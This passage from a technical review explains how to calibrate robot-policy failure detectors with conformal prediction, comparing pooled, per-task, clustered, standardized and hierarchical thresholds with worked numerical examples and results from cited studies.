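The same averaging affects unusual scenes. *VLA-FAIL* tests its robots in ordinary scenes and in altered ones, with changes such as new object positions or extra objects. The policies fail in most of the altered scenes, so these supply few successes and have little weight in calibration. If they supply 5% of a task's successes, a threshold can meet a 5% false-alarm target even if it raises a false alarm on every one of those successes.

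Narrower groups give more specific guarantees, which also hold for the broader groups that contain them. If the false-alarm rate is at most 10% for each cup, it is at most 10% for the Mixer task as a whole, but the reverse doesn't hold. But each narrower group has less data. Splitting the Mixer task's 20 calibration successes by cup would leave about ten for each.

The operator also needs a rule for assigning rollouts to groups. The rule can use only information available before an alarm might be needed, such as the instruction or the first camera image, and not the rollout's final length. A deployed robot might need a language model or a classifier to match requests to tasks. The classifier's mistakes don't break the guarantee if the same classifier also sorted the calibration rollouts. The guarantee then holds for requests that the classifier labels as cube stacking, which may differ slightly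 from the actual cube-stacking requests. But if people sort the calibration rollouts by hand and a classifier sorts the new ones, the two sets may differ systematically, and the proof no longer applies.

### Choosing the groups before seeing the scores

The operator must choose the groups without looking at the calibration scores. Otherwise the grouping depends on the calibration rollouts but not on the new rollout, so the calibration rollouts and the new one are no longer exchangeable.

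Suppose a task has 19 calibration successes and α = 0.1. The correct threshold is the second-largest peak, and the false-alarm rate is 2/20, or 10%. Suppose the operator then looks at the two rollouts with the highest peaks, notices that a mug's handle pointed left in both, and makes "handle left" a separate task. The remaining 17 successes give k = ⌈0.9 × 18⌉ = 17, so the new threshold is their largest peak, which was the third-largest of the original 19. If the handle's direction was a coincidence that doesn't recur, every new rollout goes into the main group, where the false-alarm rate is now 3/20, or 15%.

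The same split would have been legitimate if the operator had made it before calibration because of a general worry about handles. Scores from other data, such as the rollouts used to train the detector, can also inform the choice. The operator can therefore group similar tasks when each has too few successes by itself.

### How many successes each task needs

A per-task threshold is finite only if α(nₖ+1) ≥ 1, so each task needs at least 9 successes at α = 0.1, 19 at 0.05 and 99 at 0.01. A pooled threshold needs the same number across all tasks combined. With ten tasks and α = 0.01, per-task thresholds need at least 990 successes in total.

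The detector never raises an alarm for a task below the minimum, so the guarantee still holds, but the detector misses all of that task's failures. An operator who looks only at the false-alarm rate could mistake this for excellent performance.

LIBERO-10 in *SAFE* is close to this limit, with about 11 successes among the 20 held-back rollouts of each seen task. Eleven successes would be enough to set a constant threshold for each task at α = 0.1, where the threshold would be the largest of the 11 peaks, but not at α = 0.05.

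Eleven successes per task is also only an average. If every task had OpenVLA's overall success rate of 53.7%, a given task would have about a 16% chance of producing fewer than nine successes in 20 rollouts, and there would be about a 70% chance of this happening in at least one of the seven seen tasks. In practice, success rates differ between tasks, so the hardest tasks are the most likely to produce fewer than nine.

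In the SimplerEnv tasks from *SAFE*, holding back a third of each task's rollouts gives about 29 calibration successes for the eggplant task but only about 13 for the task of putting an apple in a drawer. At α = 0.05, the eggplant task would have a finite threshold, but the detector would never raise an alarm in the apple task, where the robot fails more often, because that task's threshold would be infinite.

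A moving band needs even more data, because only the successes used to set its width count toward the minimum. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAFE's implementation uses 30% of the calibration successes for the mean and scale and 70% for the width. Eleven successes would leave seven or eight for the width, fewer than the minimum of nine, so the band would be infinite at α = 0.1. The lowest α with a finite band would be 1/9, or about 11%, with eight successes, and 1/8, or 12.5%, with seven.

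| Target level | Successes for a constant threshold | Successes for a 30/70 moving band | Average held-back rollouts for the band, at 53.7% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 13 | 24 |
| 5% | 19 | 28 | 52 |
| 1% | 99 | 142 | 264 |

The 20 held-back rollouts per task in LIBERO-10 would usually be too few to build a separate band, even at a 10% target. A separate band would be useful because its mean would follow the typical course of one task instead of an average over dissimilar tasks.

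Liu and colleagues developed a monitor that predicts how the robot's next planned movements will change what its cameras see, and scores the prediction for signs of failure. In simulation, they held out 50 successful runs for calibration across the ten tasks of LIBERO-10, or five per task on average, and 32 across eight tasks of another benchmark, RoboTwin, or four per task on average. They averaged their results over five target levels from 5% to 25%. With five successful runs, a constant per-task threshold would be finite only at the 20% and 25% levels.

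The real-robot experiments use a separately tuned policy and separate calibration data for each of three tasks. The data include 50 successful runs of folding a cloth, 20 of stacking plates and 20 of picking up cubes. A 30/70 split of 20 successes leaves 14 to set the width of a band, which is enough for a 10% target but not for 5%.

### Detectors with two scores

Some detectors, including *ReAP* and *VLA-FAIL*, use two scores and raise an alarm when either one crosses its threshold. If each threshold has a false-alarm rate of at most α, the combined rate can be as high as 2α, because the two scores' false alarms may occur on different rollouts. A 5% target for each score therefore guarantees only that the detector's false-alarm rate is at most 10%.

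To guarantee α overall, the operator can calibrate each score at α/2. This raises the minimum number of successes per task to 2/α − 1, which is 19 for a 10% target and 39 for 5%. Alternatively, the operator can use other data to put the two scores on a common scale, take the higher of the two at each moment, and calibrate that as a single score. This requires only the usual minimum number of successes.

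### How far the true rate can be from the target

Nine successes are enough for a finite threshold at α = 0.1, but not for a reliable one. The guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, so once the operator has computed a threshold from one set, the task's false-alarm rate F is fixed and may be far from α.

If ties never occur, the distribution of F is known exactly and doesn't depend on the scores. Replace each calibration peak by the share of all successful rollouts of the task that would have a higher peak. These shares are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The threshold is the j-th largest calibration peak, with j = ⌊α(n+1)⌋, so F is the j-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers. This quantity has a Beta distribution with parameters j and n+1−j. Its mean is j/(n+1), and its variance is

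j(n+1−j) / ((n+1)²(n+2)).

This result requires independent calibration rollouts, a stronger assumption than exchangeability. Vovk (2012) studies the same question under the name "training-conditional validity".

The chance that F exceeds some value x comes from a simple count. It happens exactly when fewer than j of the n calibration peaks are among the highest share x of all possible peaks. With 20 successes and α = 0.1, j = 2, and the chance that F exceeds 20% is the chance that at most one of 20 peaks is in the top fifth:

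0.8²⁰ + 20 × 0.2 × 0.8¹⁹ ≈ 6.9%.

That is a small risk for one task, but a robot with 20 tasks has 20 thresholds. If their calibration sets are independent, the chance that at least one task has a true rate above 20% is 1 − 0.931²⁰, or about 76%. The table gives the corresponding figures for other sample sizes, all at α = 0.1.

| Successes per task | Mean of F | Standard deviation of F | Chance that F exceeds 20% | Chance for at least one of 20 tasks |
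|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10.0% | 9.0 points | 13% | 94% |
| 11 | 8.3% | 7.7 points | 9% | 83% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 6.3 points | 7% | 76% |
| 50 | 9.8% | 4.1 points | 2% | 31% |
| 200 | 10.0% | 2.1 points | under 0.01% | 0.1% |

The average false-alarm rate does not rise steadily with the sample size, because j has to be a whole number. With 18 successes, the threshold is the largest peak and the average rate is 1/19, or about 5%. One more success moves the threshold to the second-largest peak and raises the average rate to exactly 10%. An operator can use the whole false-alarm allowance by collecting 9, 19 or 29 successes, or any other number for which α(n+1) is whole.

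An operator may want more than a good average, such as 95% confidence that a task's true rate is at most 10%. Even if the threshold is the largest peak among n calibration successes, the true rate exceeds 10% with probability 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when n is at least 29. A 5% limit requires at least 59 successes, and a 1% limit requires at least 299. To have 95% confidence that 20 tasks all meet the 10% limit, the operator needs 57 successes per task.

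Requiring this confidence lowers the detection rate. In the running example, failed peaks average 2 standard deviations above successful ones, and the largest of 29 successful peaks is typically also about 2 standard deviations above the successful average. With its threshold set at that largest peak, the detector catches about half of the failures, compared with 76% at a threshold with a false-alarm rate of exactly 10%.

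A per-task threshold is worth having when the error from pooling different tasks is larger than the error from using one task's small sample. Suppose a large pool puts the shared threshold at 1.28, and one task's scores are 0.3 standard deviations higher than the rest. The shared threshold then gives that task a false-alarm rate of about 16%, six points above the target. That error is about the same as the standard deviation of the false-alarm rate for a per-task threshold set with 20 successes. For smaller shifts, the shared threshold will usually be closer to the target. With a shift of 1.5, as in the ten-task example, the per-task threshold is much better even with 20 successes. With 200 successes per task, the shift at which the two errors are about equal falls to about 0.1.

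### Twenty successes on a real robot

*VLA-FAIL* calibrates its detector on this few successes. The detector needs no failed rollouts for training and uses two scores. One measures how far the VLA's internal features are from those in the policy's training data. The other measures how much consecutive action chunks differ where they overlap. Large differences suggest that the policy keeps changing its plan.

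The researchers tested two VLAs, π0.5 and X-VLA, on six real-robot tasks. They calibrated a constant threshold on 20 successes per task with a target level of 5%. The rank formula gives k = ⌈0.95 × 21⌉ = 20, so the threshold is the largest of the 20 calibration scores. A single successful rollout with an unusually high score therefore sets the threshold. The same is true of any sample of 19 to 38 successes at this level.

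*VLA-FAIL* reports in its appendix that one outlier in the calibration set can raise the threshold considerably, and that some methods therefore detected few failures in some tasks. The table gives detection rates for each score alone and for the combined detector. It leaves out the cup-stacking task, for which the paper prints identical values for both VLAs, probably because of a copying error.

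| Task | VLA | Detection, feature distance | Detection, plan disagreement | Detection, either | False alarms, either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | X-VLA | 7% | 47% | 52% | 0% |
| Blocks | π0.5 | 3% | 82% | 82% | 14% |
| Drawer | X-VLA | 96% | 40% | 96% | 7% |
| Drawer | π0.5 | 61% | 50% | 69% | 33% |
| Kitchen | X-VLA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 14% |
| Kitchen | π0.5 | 1% | 89% | 89% | 12% |
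| Stack T | X-VLA | 87% | 89% | 89% | 0% |
| Stack T | π0.5 | 53% | 35% | 66% | 0% |
| Mixer | X-VLA | 89% | 90% | 92% | 17% |
| Mixer | π0.5 | 24% | 17% | 33% | 0% |

The feature distance caught only 7% of X-VLA's failures in the Blocks task, where the robot stacks one small block on another, because the threshold was too high. The distance still ranked most failures above most successes. Its average precision, the share of alarms that are real averaged over all possible thresholds, was 0.83, compared with about 0.54 for a random score.

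In the running example, the largest of 20 ordinary peaks is typically about 1.8, and a threshold set there catches 57% of failures. If one calibration success is an outlier with a peak of 4, the detection rate falls to 2%. If one success in 50 is such an outlier, a set of 20 has a 33% chance of containing at least one. With 200 successes, the threshold at α = 0.05 would be the tenth-largest peak, and a single outlier would hardly move it.

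The false-alarm rates were close to the theoretical rate on average but varied widely between tasks. In theory, each score should average 1/21, or 4.8%. Over the ten combinations in the table, the feature distance averaged 4.8% and the plan disagreement 7.7%. The combined detector averaged 9.7%, near the 10% limit for two scores with 5% targets. The exact match for the feature distance is partly luck, because many of these rates come from only a few rollouts.

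The highest false-alarm rate was for π0.5 in the Drawer task, where the plan disagreement alone flagged 25% of successes. About 67 successes remained for testing, so the rate is fairly well measured. If the threshold was the largest of 20 randomly chosen calibration scores, a rate this high should occur in fewer than 1% of random splits. But the table covers 20 combinations of task, VLA and score. If these were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be about one in eight, so this one could be due to bad luck.

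Calibration also used up successful rollouts that could have tested the thresholds. In the Stack T task, the robot has to stand one T-shaped object on top of another, and X-VLA succeeded in 21% of 104 rollouts, or about 22 times. Calibration used 20 of these successes, so the 0% false-alarm rate for X-VLA on this task is based on only about two rollouts. At that success rate, collecting 20 successes for calibration takes about 95 attempts on average, and testing the threshold properly would take many more.

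For its simulated experiments, *VLA-FAIL* uses broader groups, with 100 calibration rollouts for each of four suites from LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered scenes. The suite based on LIBERO-10 has ten tasks, so there are about ten rollouts per task, too few for most of the tasks to have a finite threshold of their own at the 5% level.

### Tasks with no calibration data

An unseen task has no calibration successes. With nₖ = 0, the formula sets the threshold to the smallest peak in an empty set, which makes it infinite for any target below 100%. *SAFE* would therefore raise no alarms in three of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks.

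The operator can run the new task until it has produced enough successes. At the 30–60% success rates that *SAFE* cites for unfamiliar tasks, nine successes would take about 15 to 30 attempts. The robot would make those attempts without a calibrated detector, before anyone knows how it tends to fail on the task. To have a finite threshold from the first attempt, the operator must use scores from other tasks, and a guarantee then requires an assumption about how the new task relates to them.

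## Methods between one shared threshold and one per task

Many tasks have some calibration successes, but too few for a reliable threshold of their own. Robot failure detectors usually either pool such tasks with others or give each one its own threshold anyway. *SAFE* and *FailureSpot* compute one band from the successes of all seen tasks. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successes per task and a 5% target, which sets each task's threshold at the largest of its 19 peaks. Each task therefore has about a 14% chance that its true false-alarm rate exceeds 10%. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) also gives each task its own constant threshold, at the 90th percentile of its calibration peaks.

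*BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) compares shared and per-task thresholds on a related problem. A simulated robot picks the best of several candidate movements, and a learned score determines whether it acts or abstains. The target was for at most 5% of executed movements to be unsafe, and each of the ten tasks had about 38 calibration decisions. With one shared threshold, the worst task, picking up ketchup, met the target in 71% of random data splits. Using a threshold for each task raised the lowest rate for any task to 93%, but the robot acted on 74% of decisions instead of 80%, and its net success rate fell from 71% to 69%.

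The theorem in *BOKBO* concerns the unsafe share of executed movements, but the calibration formula bounds the share of all decisions that are both executed and unsafe. If the robot acts 74% of the time, a 5% bound on the share of all decisions allows up to 6.8% of executed movements to be unsafe. The per-task thresholds still show how much tasks can differ, ranging from 0.041 for ketchup to 0.78 for cream cheese.

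Four methods fall between one shared threshold and one per task: clustering similar tasks, standardizing each task's scores, fitting thresholds to overlapping groups, and taking the larger of the pooled and per-task thresholds. No paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to test any of them on robot failure scores, so the evidence for them comes from theory and from other kinds of data.

### Clustering tasks with similar scores

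Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, developed clustered conformal prediction for image classifiers with up to 1,000 classes. With tasks in place of classes, it works like this:

1. Randomly split the calibration successes into two parts.
2. In the first part, summarize each task by the quantiles of its peak scores at the 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% levels, and at 1−α if that is a different level.
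3. Group tasks with similar quantiles using k-means, a standard algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters.
4. In the second part, compute one conformal threshold for each cluster from the successes of all its tasks.

At α = 0.1, a task with fewer than nine successes in the first part doesn't join a cluster and instead gets a threshold pooled over all tasks.

The scores that set the thresholds play no part in forming the clusters, so the rank argument applies to each cluster. Its false-alarm rate, averaged over its tasks, is at most α. The rate for a single task depends on how alike the tasks are. Suppose that for any two tasks in the cluster and any threshold, the shares of successes above the threshold differ by at most ε. (The largest such difference is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the two distributions.) The cluster's rate is a weighted average of its tasks'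 rates, so no task's rate can be more than ε above it:

P(false alarm | task k) ≤ α + ε.

If every task in the cluster has the same score distribution, ε is zero and each task has the full task-conditional guarantee. The bound is often loose. For example, if two equally common tasks have peak scores that follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0.3 apart, ε is about 12%, so the bound at α = 0.1 is 22%. The actual false-alarm rates are about 7% and 13%.

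However, the guarantee depends on ε, which an operator with little data can't measure. If we draw two samples of 20 successes from the same task, their largest difference is 25 percentage points on average, so identical tasks would look quite different.

Ding and colleagues tested the method on four image collections. An error here means that the true label's score is above the threshold, so the classifier's set of plausible labels leaves it out. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a single threshold with a target error rate of 10% gave an error rate of 49% for water jugs and under 1% for flamingos. The table shows how far each class's error rate was from 10%, averaged over all classes, for the simplest of their three scores.

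| Calibration images per class | One threshold | One per class | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 points | 7.7 points | 4.9 points |
| 20 | 5.2 points | 5.4 points | 3.9 points |
| 50 | 5.3 points | 3.4 points | 3.1 points |
| 75 | 5.2 points | 2.8 points | 2.8 points |

Clustering helped most at around 20 to 50 images per class. With a second score, designed to behave more evenly across inputs, a single threshold was within 2.6 points at 20 images per class, and clustering didn't improve on it.

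These results may not carry over to robots, which usually have far fewer tasks than ImageNet has classes. Ding and colleagues use a share K/(K+75) of the data for clustering, where K is the number of classes with enough examples. This share is 93% with 1,000 classes but 12% with ten tasks. Each of the ten tasks would then need about 77 successes to supply the minimum of nine for clustering. With 20 successes per task, every task would fall below that minimum, and the method would produce a single pooled threshold. The operator could instead use half of each task's 20 successes for clustering. The peak scores from those ten successes are often enough to recognize a task whose scores are 1.5 standard deviations higher than the rest, but not one whose scores are 0.3 standard deviations higher.

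The method can also fail for tasks that don't join a cluster. If the high-scoring tenth task in the running example is also the hardest, it may have too few successes to join a cluster, so it gets the pooled threshold of 1.57 and a false-alarm rate of 47%. The other nine get their own threshold and a rate of 10%. The overall rate is then about 14%, so even the marginal guarantee no longer holds. A pooled threshold keeps the average at α only if all tasks use it, because the low rates of some tasks must offset the high rates of others. The operator can avoid this by treating the leftover tasks as one more cluster and calibrating it on their successes alone.

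Known categories, such as the eight broad skills in LIBERO-X, can replace learned clusters. This is per-task calibration with wider groups and uses no data for clustering. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) compares the two options for classes arranged in a hierarchy. It concludes that clusters based on scores are better for conformal prediction, while the hierarchy gives more insight into the underlying process.

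### Standardizing each task's scores

If tasks differ mainly in how high their scores are and how much they vary, the operator can remove those differences before pooling. Let mₖ be the mean peak of successful rollouts of task k, and sₖ their standard deviation. The operator replaces each peak by

z = (peak − mₖ)/sₖ

and computes one conformal threshold c from the z values of all tasks. On the original scale, the threshold for task k is mₖ + c·sₖ.

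Suppose the robot presses a button in half of its successes and folds a cloth in the other half. The peaks follow bell curves, with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.05 for the button and mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.1 for the cloth. At α = 0.1, a shared threshold on the raw scores is 0.68, which gives the cloth task a false-alarm rate of 20% and the button task almost no false alarms. After standardization, c is 1.28, so the thresholds become 0.26 for the button and 0.73 for the cloth, and both tasks have a false-alarm rate of 10%.

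Now suppose that the cloth task has the same mean and standard deviation but a longer upper tail, because the robot sometimes needs several attempts to grasp the cloth. Let its peaks start at 0.5 and follow an exponential distribution from there. Standardization doesn't change the shape of the distribution, so the false-alarm rates differ again:

| Target level | Button task | Cloth task |
|---|---|---|
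| 10% | 9.9% | 10.1% |
| 5% | 3.8% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1.9% |

At a 10% target, the two tasks happen to have almost the same false alarm rate, but at 1%, nearly all false alarms come from the cloth task. An operator who checked the method at 10% and then lowered the target would not expect this.

Other shapes also lead to unequal false-alarm rates at 10%. If the robot drops the cloth and tries again in 15% of successful cloth rollouts, and those rollouts have much higher peaks than the rest, the false-alarm rate is 15% for the cloth and 5% for the button.

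The guarantee is therefore still marginal. *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* (2023) studies when this kind of scaling also gives a conditional guarantee, for numerical predictions whose noise varies. A conditional guarantee without splitting the data requires an assumption about the distribution. Here the standardized score would have to be a pivotal quantity, meaning it has the same distribution for every task.

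As with the moving band, even the marginal guarantee requires the operator to estimate mₖ and sₖ from different rollouts than the ones used to set c. If the same rollouts are used for both, each calibration peak shifts the mean toward itself and widens the spread, but a new peak doesn't affect either. With many tasks, bell-curve peaks and a 10% target, the true false-alarm rate is about 16% with five successful rollouts per task and about 11.5% with 20.

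*Foresight* (2026), a robot failure detector that predicts how a scene will develop, uses a similar method. It subtracts a mean and divides by a spread at each moment of the rollout, but it computes both over the whole calibration set rather than for each task. It also uses the same successes to compute the mean, the spread and the final quantile.

Standardization makes low targets possible with little data from each task. At α = 0.01, ten tasks need 99 successes in total, instead of 990, for a finite threshold. But a task's own false-alarm rate depends on how well a few rollouts determine the mean and spread of its scores. With ten successes, the standard error of the mean is about 0.32 standard deviations. If the estimated mean is too low by that much, a task with a 10% target has a false-alarm rate of about 17%.

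### Thresholds for overlapping groups

Each rollout belongs to exactly one task and one cluster. An operator may also want guarantees for groups that overlap, such as soft-object tasks and long tasks, which both include a long cloth task. Calibrating separately for every combination of groups would leave little data for each.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, use quantile regression instead. The threshold is a sum of coefficients, one for each group that the rollout belongs to. With the two groups above, it is

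threshold = β₀ + β₁·(1 if the object is soft) + β₂·(1 if the task is long).

The method uses the "pinball" loss to measure how badly a threshold θ fits a peak S. The loss is (1−α)(S − θ) if the peak is above the threshold and α(θ − S) if it is below. To test a new rollout, the operator adds the rollout and its peak to the calibration successes, finds the coefficients that minimize the total loss, and raises an alarm if the new peak is above the fitted threshold.

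Raising the threshold slightly for all soft-object rollouts increases the loss by α per unit for each peak below the threshold and reduces it by 1−α per unit for each peak above it. These effects cancel at the minimum, so a share α of soft-object peaks lies above the threshold, apart from peaks exactly on it. The same holds for every other group in the regression. The fit treats the new rollout the same way as the calibration rollouts, so its chance of a false alarm is also at most α in each group.

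For independent rollouts with continuous scores, the false-alarm rate in a group G lies between

α − d/((n+1)·P(G)) and α,

where d is the number of coefficients, n the number of calibration successes and P(G) the group's share of all successes. The three coefficients above cover soft and rigid objects, long and short tasks, and the overall average. With 75 successes and groups that each contain half of them, the rate at α = 0.1 is between 2% and 10%. With 299 successes, it is between 8% and 10%.

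The guarantee covers soft-object tasks as a group and long tasks as a group, but not long soft-object tasks as a separate group. Suppose the four combinations of task length and object type are equally common, and peak scores in successful runs have standard deviation 1. Their mean is 1.5 for long soft-object tasks and 0 for the other three combinations.

| Combination | False-alarm rate, pooled threshold | False-alarm rate, regression |
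|---|---|---|
| Rigid, short | 2.5% | 16% |
| Rigid, long | 2.5% | 4% |
| Soft, short | 2.5% | 4% |
| Soft, long | 32% | 16% |

With the regression, the rate is exactly 10% for soft objects, rigid objects, long tasks and short tasks. But the combination with high scores still has a rate of 16%, as does the easiest combination. A sum of separate effects can't represent a difficulty that arises only when two properties occur together. The operator could add a coefficient for that combination, or for each task, but at α = 0.1 every group with its own coefficient needs at least nine successes. With fewer, the fitted threshold can rise without limit as the new peak rises, so the detector never raises an alarm.

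*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a single regression for all new cases instead of refitting it for every new rollout, and it also allows partial membership in a group. A robot operator may not need a single regression to avoid repeated refitting. The cutoff depends only on the groups that a rollout belongs to, so the operator can compute it once for each combination of groups before deployment. Leaving the new rollout out of an ordinary quantile regression is simpler but less reliable. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, this produced clearly too many errors once the number of coefficients reached 5–10% of the number of calibration points, which is four to eight coefficients for 75 successes.

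### Taking the larger of two thresholds

The last method computes both the pooled threshold q and the per-task threshold qₖ, and uses the larger. Raising a threshold never adds false alarms, so the per-task false-alarm bound of qₖ still holds.

In *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, Aldirawi and Guo (2026) prove a more general result for prediction sets. Each of several overlapping groups gets its own threshold, and each case uses the largest threshold among its groups. Every group's bound then holds, though the rule may be stricter than necessary. The larger-of-two rule is the special case in which each rollout belongs to two groups, its task and the set of all rollouts. Aldirawi and Guo tested their methods on simulated data and on scores from a classifier for diabetic eye disease.

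Per-task thresholds already bound every task's false-alarm rate, but the pooled threshold adds protection against unlucky calibration sets. With 20 successes for each of the ten tasks in the running example and α = 0.1, there is a 51% chance that at least one per-task threshold has a true false-alarm rate above 20%. If a large pool puts q at 1.57, the larger-of-two rule keeps the rate at or below 6% for the nine ordinary tasks. Only the tenth task can still exceed 20%, so the chance drops to 7%.

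The price is missed failures. If failed peaks average 2 above successful ones and calibration data are plentiful, the detection rates are:

| Rule | Nine ordinary tasks | Tenth task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled threshold | 67% | 97% | 70% |
| Per-task thresholds | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Larger of the two | 67% | 76% | 68% |

Each task gets the lower of its two detection rates, so the average detection rate is below that of either simpler rule. The overall false-alarm rate is about 6%, so the operator loses detections without using the full false-alarm allowance.

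The rule also needs as much data as per-task calibration. At α = 0.1, qₖ is infinite for a task with fewer than nine successes, and so is the larger of the two thresholds. Switching only those tasks to the pooled threshold could push the overall rate above α, as with the unclustered tasks. Singh and colleagues avoid this by switching the whole deployment to a shared threshold when data are too scarce, but they lose the separate bound for each task.

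Aldirawi and Guo's second method can be applied to standardized scores to limit the false-alarm rate of every task. The operator first uses separate data to estimate an offset for each task, such as its mean peak, and subtracts it from that task's scores. The operator then computes a threshold for each task from the adjusted scores and applies the largest one to all tasks. Every task's false-alarm rate is at most α on average, however bad the offsets are. But the largest of many noisy thresholds tends to be high. With ten tasks, 19 successes per task and offsets that remove all differences between tasks, the threshold at α = 0.1 typically gives a false-alarm rate of about 2% and detects about 50% of failures. A threshold with a 10% false-alarm rate would detect 76%.

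## Treating tasks as random draws

To guarantee a false-alarm rate for an unseen task, the operator must assume some connection between that task and the seen ones. The usual assumption is that seen and unseen tasks come from the same population.

Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, illustrate the idea with a study that samples classrooms from a city and then several children from each classroom. The task is to predict the test score of a child from a classroom outside the sample. For a failure detector, tasks take the place of classrooms and successful rollouts take the place of children. The model has two levels:

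1. K+1 tasks come independently from a population of tasks. Each task k has its own distribution Πₖ of peak scores in successful rollouts.
2. Task k produces Nₖ successes, whose peak scores are independent draws from Πₖ. The number Nₖ may depend on Πₖ.

Tasks 1 to K are the calibration tasks. Task K+1 is new, and the operator has no scores from it. The operator wants a threshold that the score of a successful attempt at the new task exceeds with probability at most α.

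As in ordinary conformal prediction, the proofs require a weaker condition than independence. Each task has a list of peak scores. Lee and colleagues call the data hierarchically exchangeable if neither reordering the K+1 lists nor reordering the scores within any list changes the lists' joint distribution.

### Why pooling fails for a new task

Two successes at the same task usually have more similar scores than two successes at different tasks. A success at a new task is therefore not exchangeable with the pooled calibration successes, and the pooled threshold can miss its target even on average.

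Suppose, as an extreme case, that all successes at a task have the same peak score and that no two tasks share a score. An operator has 50 successes from each of four tasks and sets α = 0.1. The pooled threshold is the ⌈0.9 × 201⌉ = 181st smallest of the 200 peaks. The 50 highest peaks all come from the highest-scoring task, so the threshold equals that task's score. Successes at a fifth task exceed it only if that task's score is the highest of the five. Because the tasks are exchangeable, this happens with probability 1/5, which is twice α.

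More rollouts per task don't lower the probability, which is still 1/5 with 5,000 successes per task, because the operator has only four independent pieces of information about how tasks differ. Adding tasks does lower it, though not steadily. The probability is 2/12, or 17%, with 11 such tasks and 11/102, or 10.8%, with 101.

The error is smaller when the tasks' scores overlap. In *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026) simulated numerical predictions for a new group, using ten calibration groups that differed widely, each with 21 observations. One method they tested sets the threshold at the 189th smallest of the 210 scores (the pooled conformal formula would use the 190th). Its error rate was 12.8%, against a target of 10%.

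### One success from each task

The simplest fix is to draw one success at random from each calibration task and ignore the rest. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018) call this "subsampling once" in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*. The K remaining scores and the new score each come from a random success within a randomly drawn task, so all K+1 scores are exchangeable in the ordinary sense. The rank argument then applies with n = K, and the threshold is the ⌈(1−α)(K+1)⌉-th smallest of the K scores.

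In the four-task example, the formula sets the threshold at the fifth smallest score, but there are only four scores, so the threshold is infinite. This is correct, because four tasks are too few for a 10% target.

The method leaves most of the data unused, and two operators with the same rollouts can get very different thresholds depending on which successes they draw. Dunn and colleagues also study three methods that use more of the data. These methods give two-sided intervals, but a failure detector needs only the upper limit. The one-sided versions work as follows.

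**Double conformal** applies the conformal formula twice. The operator computes a threshold for each task at level α/2, then takes a conformal quantile of those K thresholds, also at level α/2, so the two error allowances add up to α. At α = 0.1, this requires at least 19 tasks with 19 successes each. With exactly that many, the threshold is the largest of all 361 scores. If every task has the same score distribution, the false-alarm rate is 1/362, or 0.3%. If all successes on a task have the same score but scores differ between tasks, as in the four-task example, the rate is 1/20, or 5%. Both rates are well below the 10% target, so the detector misses failures it could have caught.

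**Pooling CDFs**, the method that missed its target in the simulation by Mallick and colleagues, gives every task equal weight, however many successes it has. For each possible threshold, the operator computes the share of each task's scores at or below it and averages these shares over tasks. The operator then picks the lowest threshold at which the average reaches 1−α. Dunn and colleagues prove only that the error rate approaches α as the number of tasks grows.

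**Repeated subsampling** repeatedly draws one success from each of the K tasks. In each draw, the new rollout's p-value is the share of the K+1 scores, including its own, that are at least as high as its own. The detector raises an alarm if the average p-value across draws is α or less. Twice an average of valid p-values is also a valid p-value, so the false-alarm rate is at most 2α. Dunn and colleagues found error rates close to α in their simulations.

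### Hierarchical conformal prediction

Hierarchical conformal prediction (HCP), the method of Lee and colleagues, uses all the successes and guarantees α itself. With K calibration tasks, it works like this:

1. Give each calibration task a weight of 1/(K+1), and divide it equally among the task's successes. Each peak score of task k then has weight 1/((K+1)Nₖ).
2. Place the remaining weight of 1/(K+1) at infinity, to stand for the unknown scores of the new task.
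3. Sort the scores and add up their weights from the lowest. The threshold T is the first score at which the total reaches 1−α. If the total never gets that far, T is infinite.

We can also write the rule in terms of the share of each task's successes that lie above the threshold. T is the lowest value for which

Σ (share of task k's scores above T) ≤ α(K+1) − 1,

where the sum runs over the K calibration tasks.

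The proof starts with a threshold q that we could compute only if we had the new task's scores. It is the 1−α quantile of the scores from all K+1 tasks, with each task given a total weight of 1/(K+1). Reordering the tasks, or the rollouts within a task, doesn't change q. By hierarchical exchangeability, the new score is therefore as likely to exceed q as a score drawn by picking one of the K+1 tasks at random and then one of its successes at random. That probability is the total weight above q, which is at most α. HCP computes its threshold T by replacing the new task's scores with infinity. T is therefore at least as high as q, so the new score exceeds T with probability at most α.

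With K = 19 and α = 0.1, each task has a weight of 0.05, and the finite scores have a total weight of 0.95. The threshold T is the score at which the running total reaches 0.9, which is 0.9/0.95 = 94.7% of the finite weight. If each task has 20 successes, T is the 360th smallest of the 380 scores, while the pooled conformal threshold would be the 343rd. The tasks' shares of scores above T can add up to at most 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 1, so one task could lie entirely above the threshold if the other 18 had no scores above it.

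How close the false-alarm rate comes to 10% depends on how much the tasks differ. If each task has a single score of its own, T is the second-highest task's score and the rate is exactly 2/20, or 10%. If all tasks have the same distribution, the new success is one of 381 exchangeable scores and the rate is 21/381, or 5.5%. In that second case, the strict threshold has no benefit and results in fewer detections. If the peak scores of failures average 2 standard deviations above those of successes, HCP detects about 65% of failures, compared with 76% at a false-alarm rate of exactly 10%.

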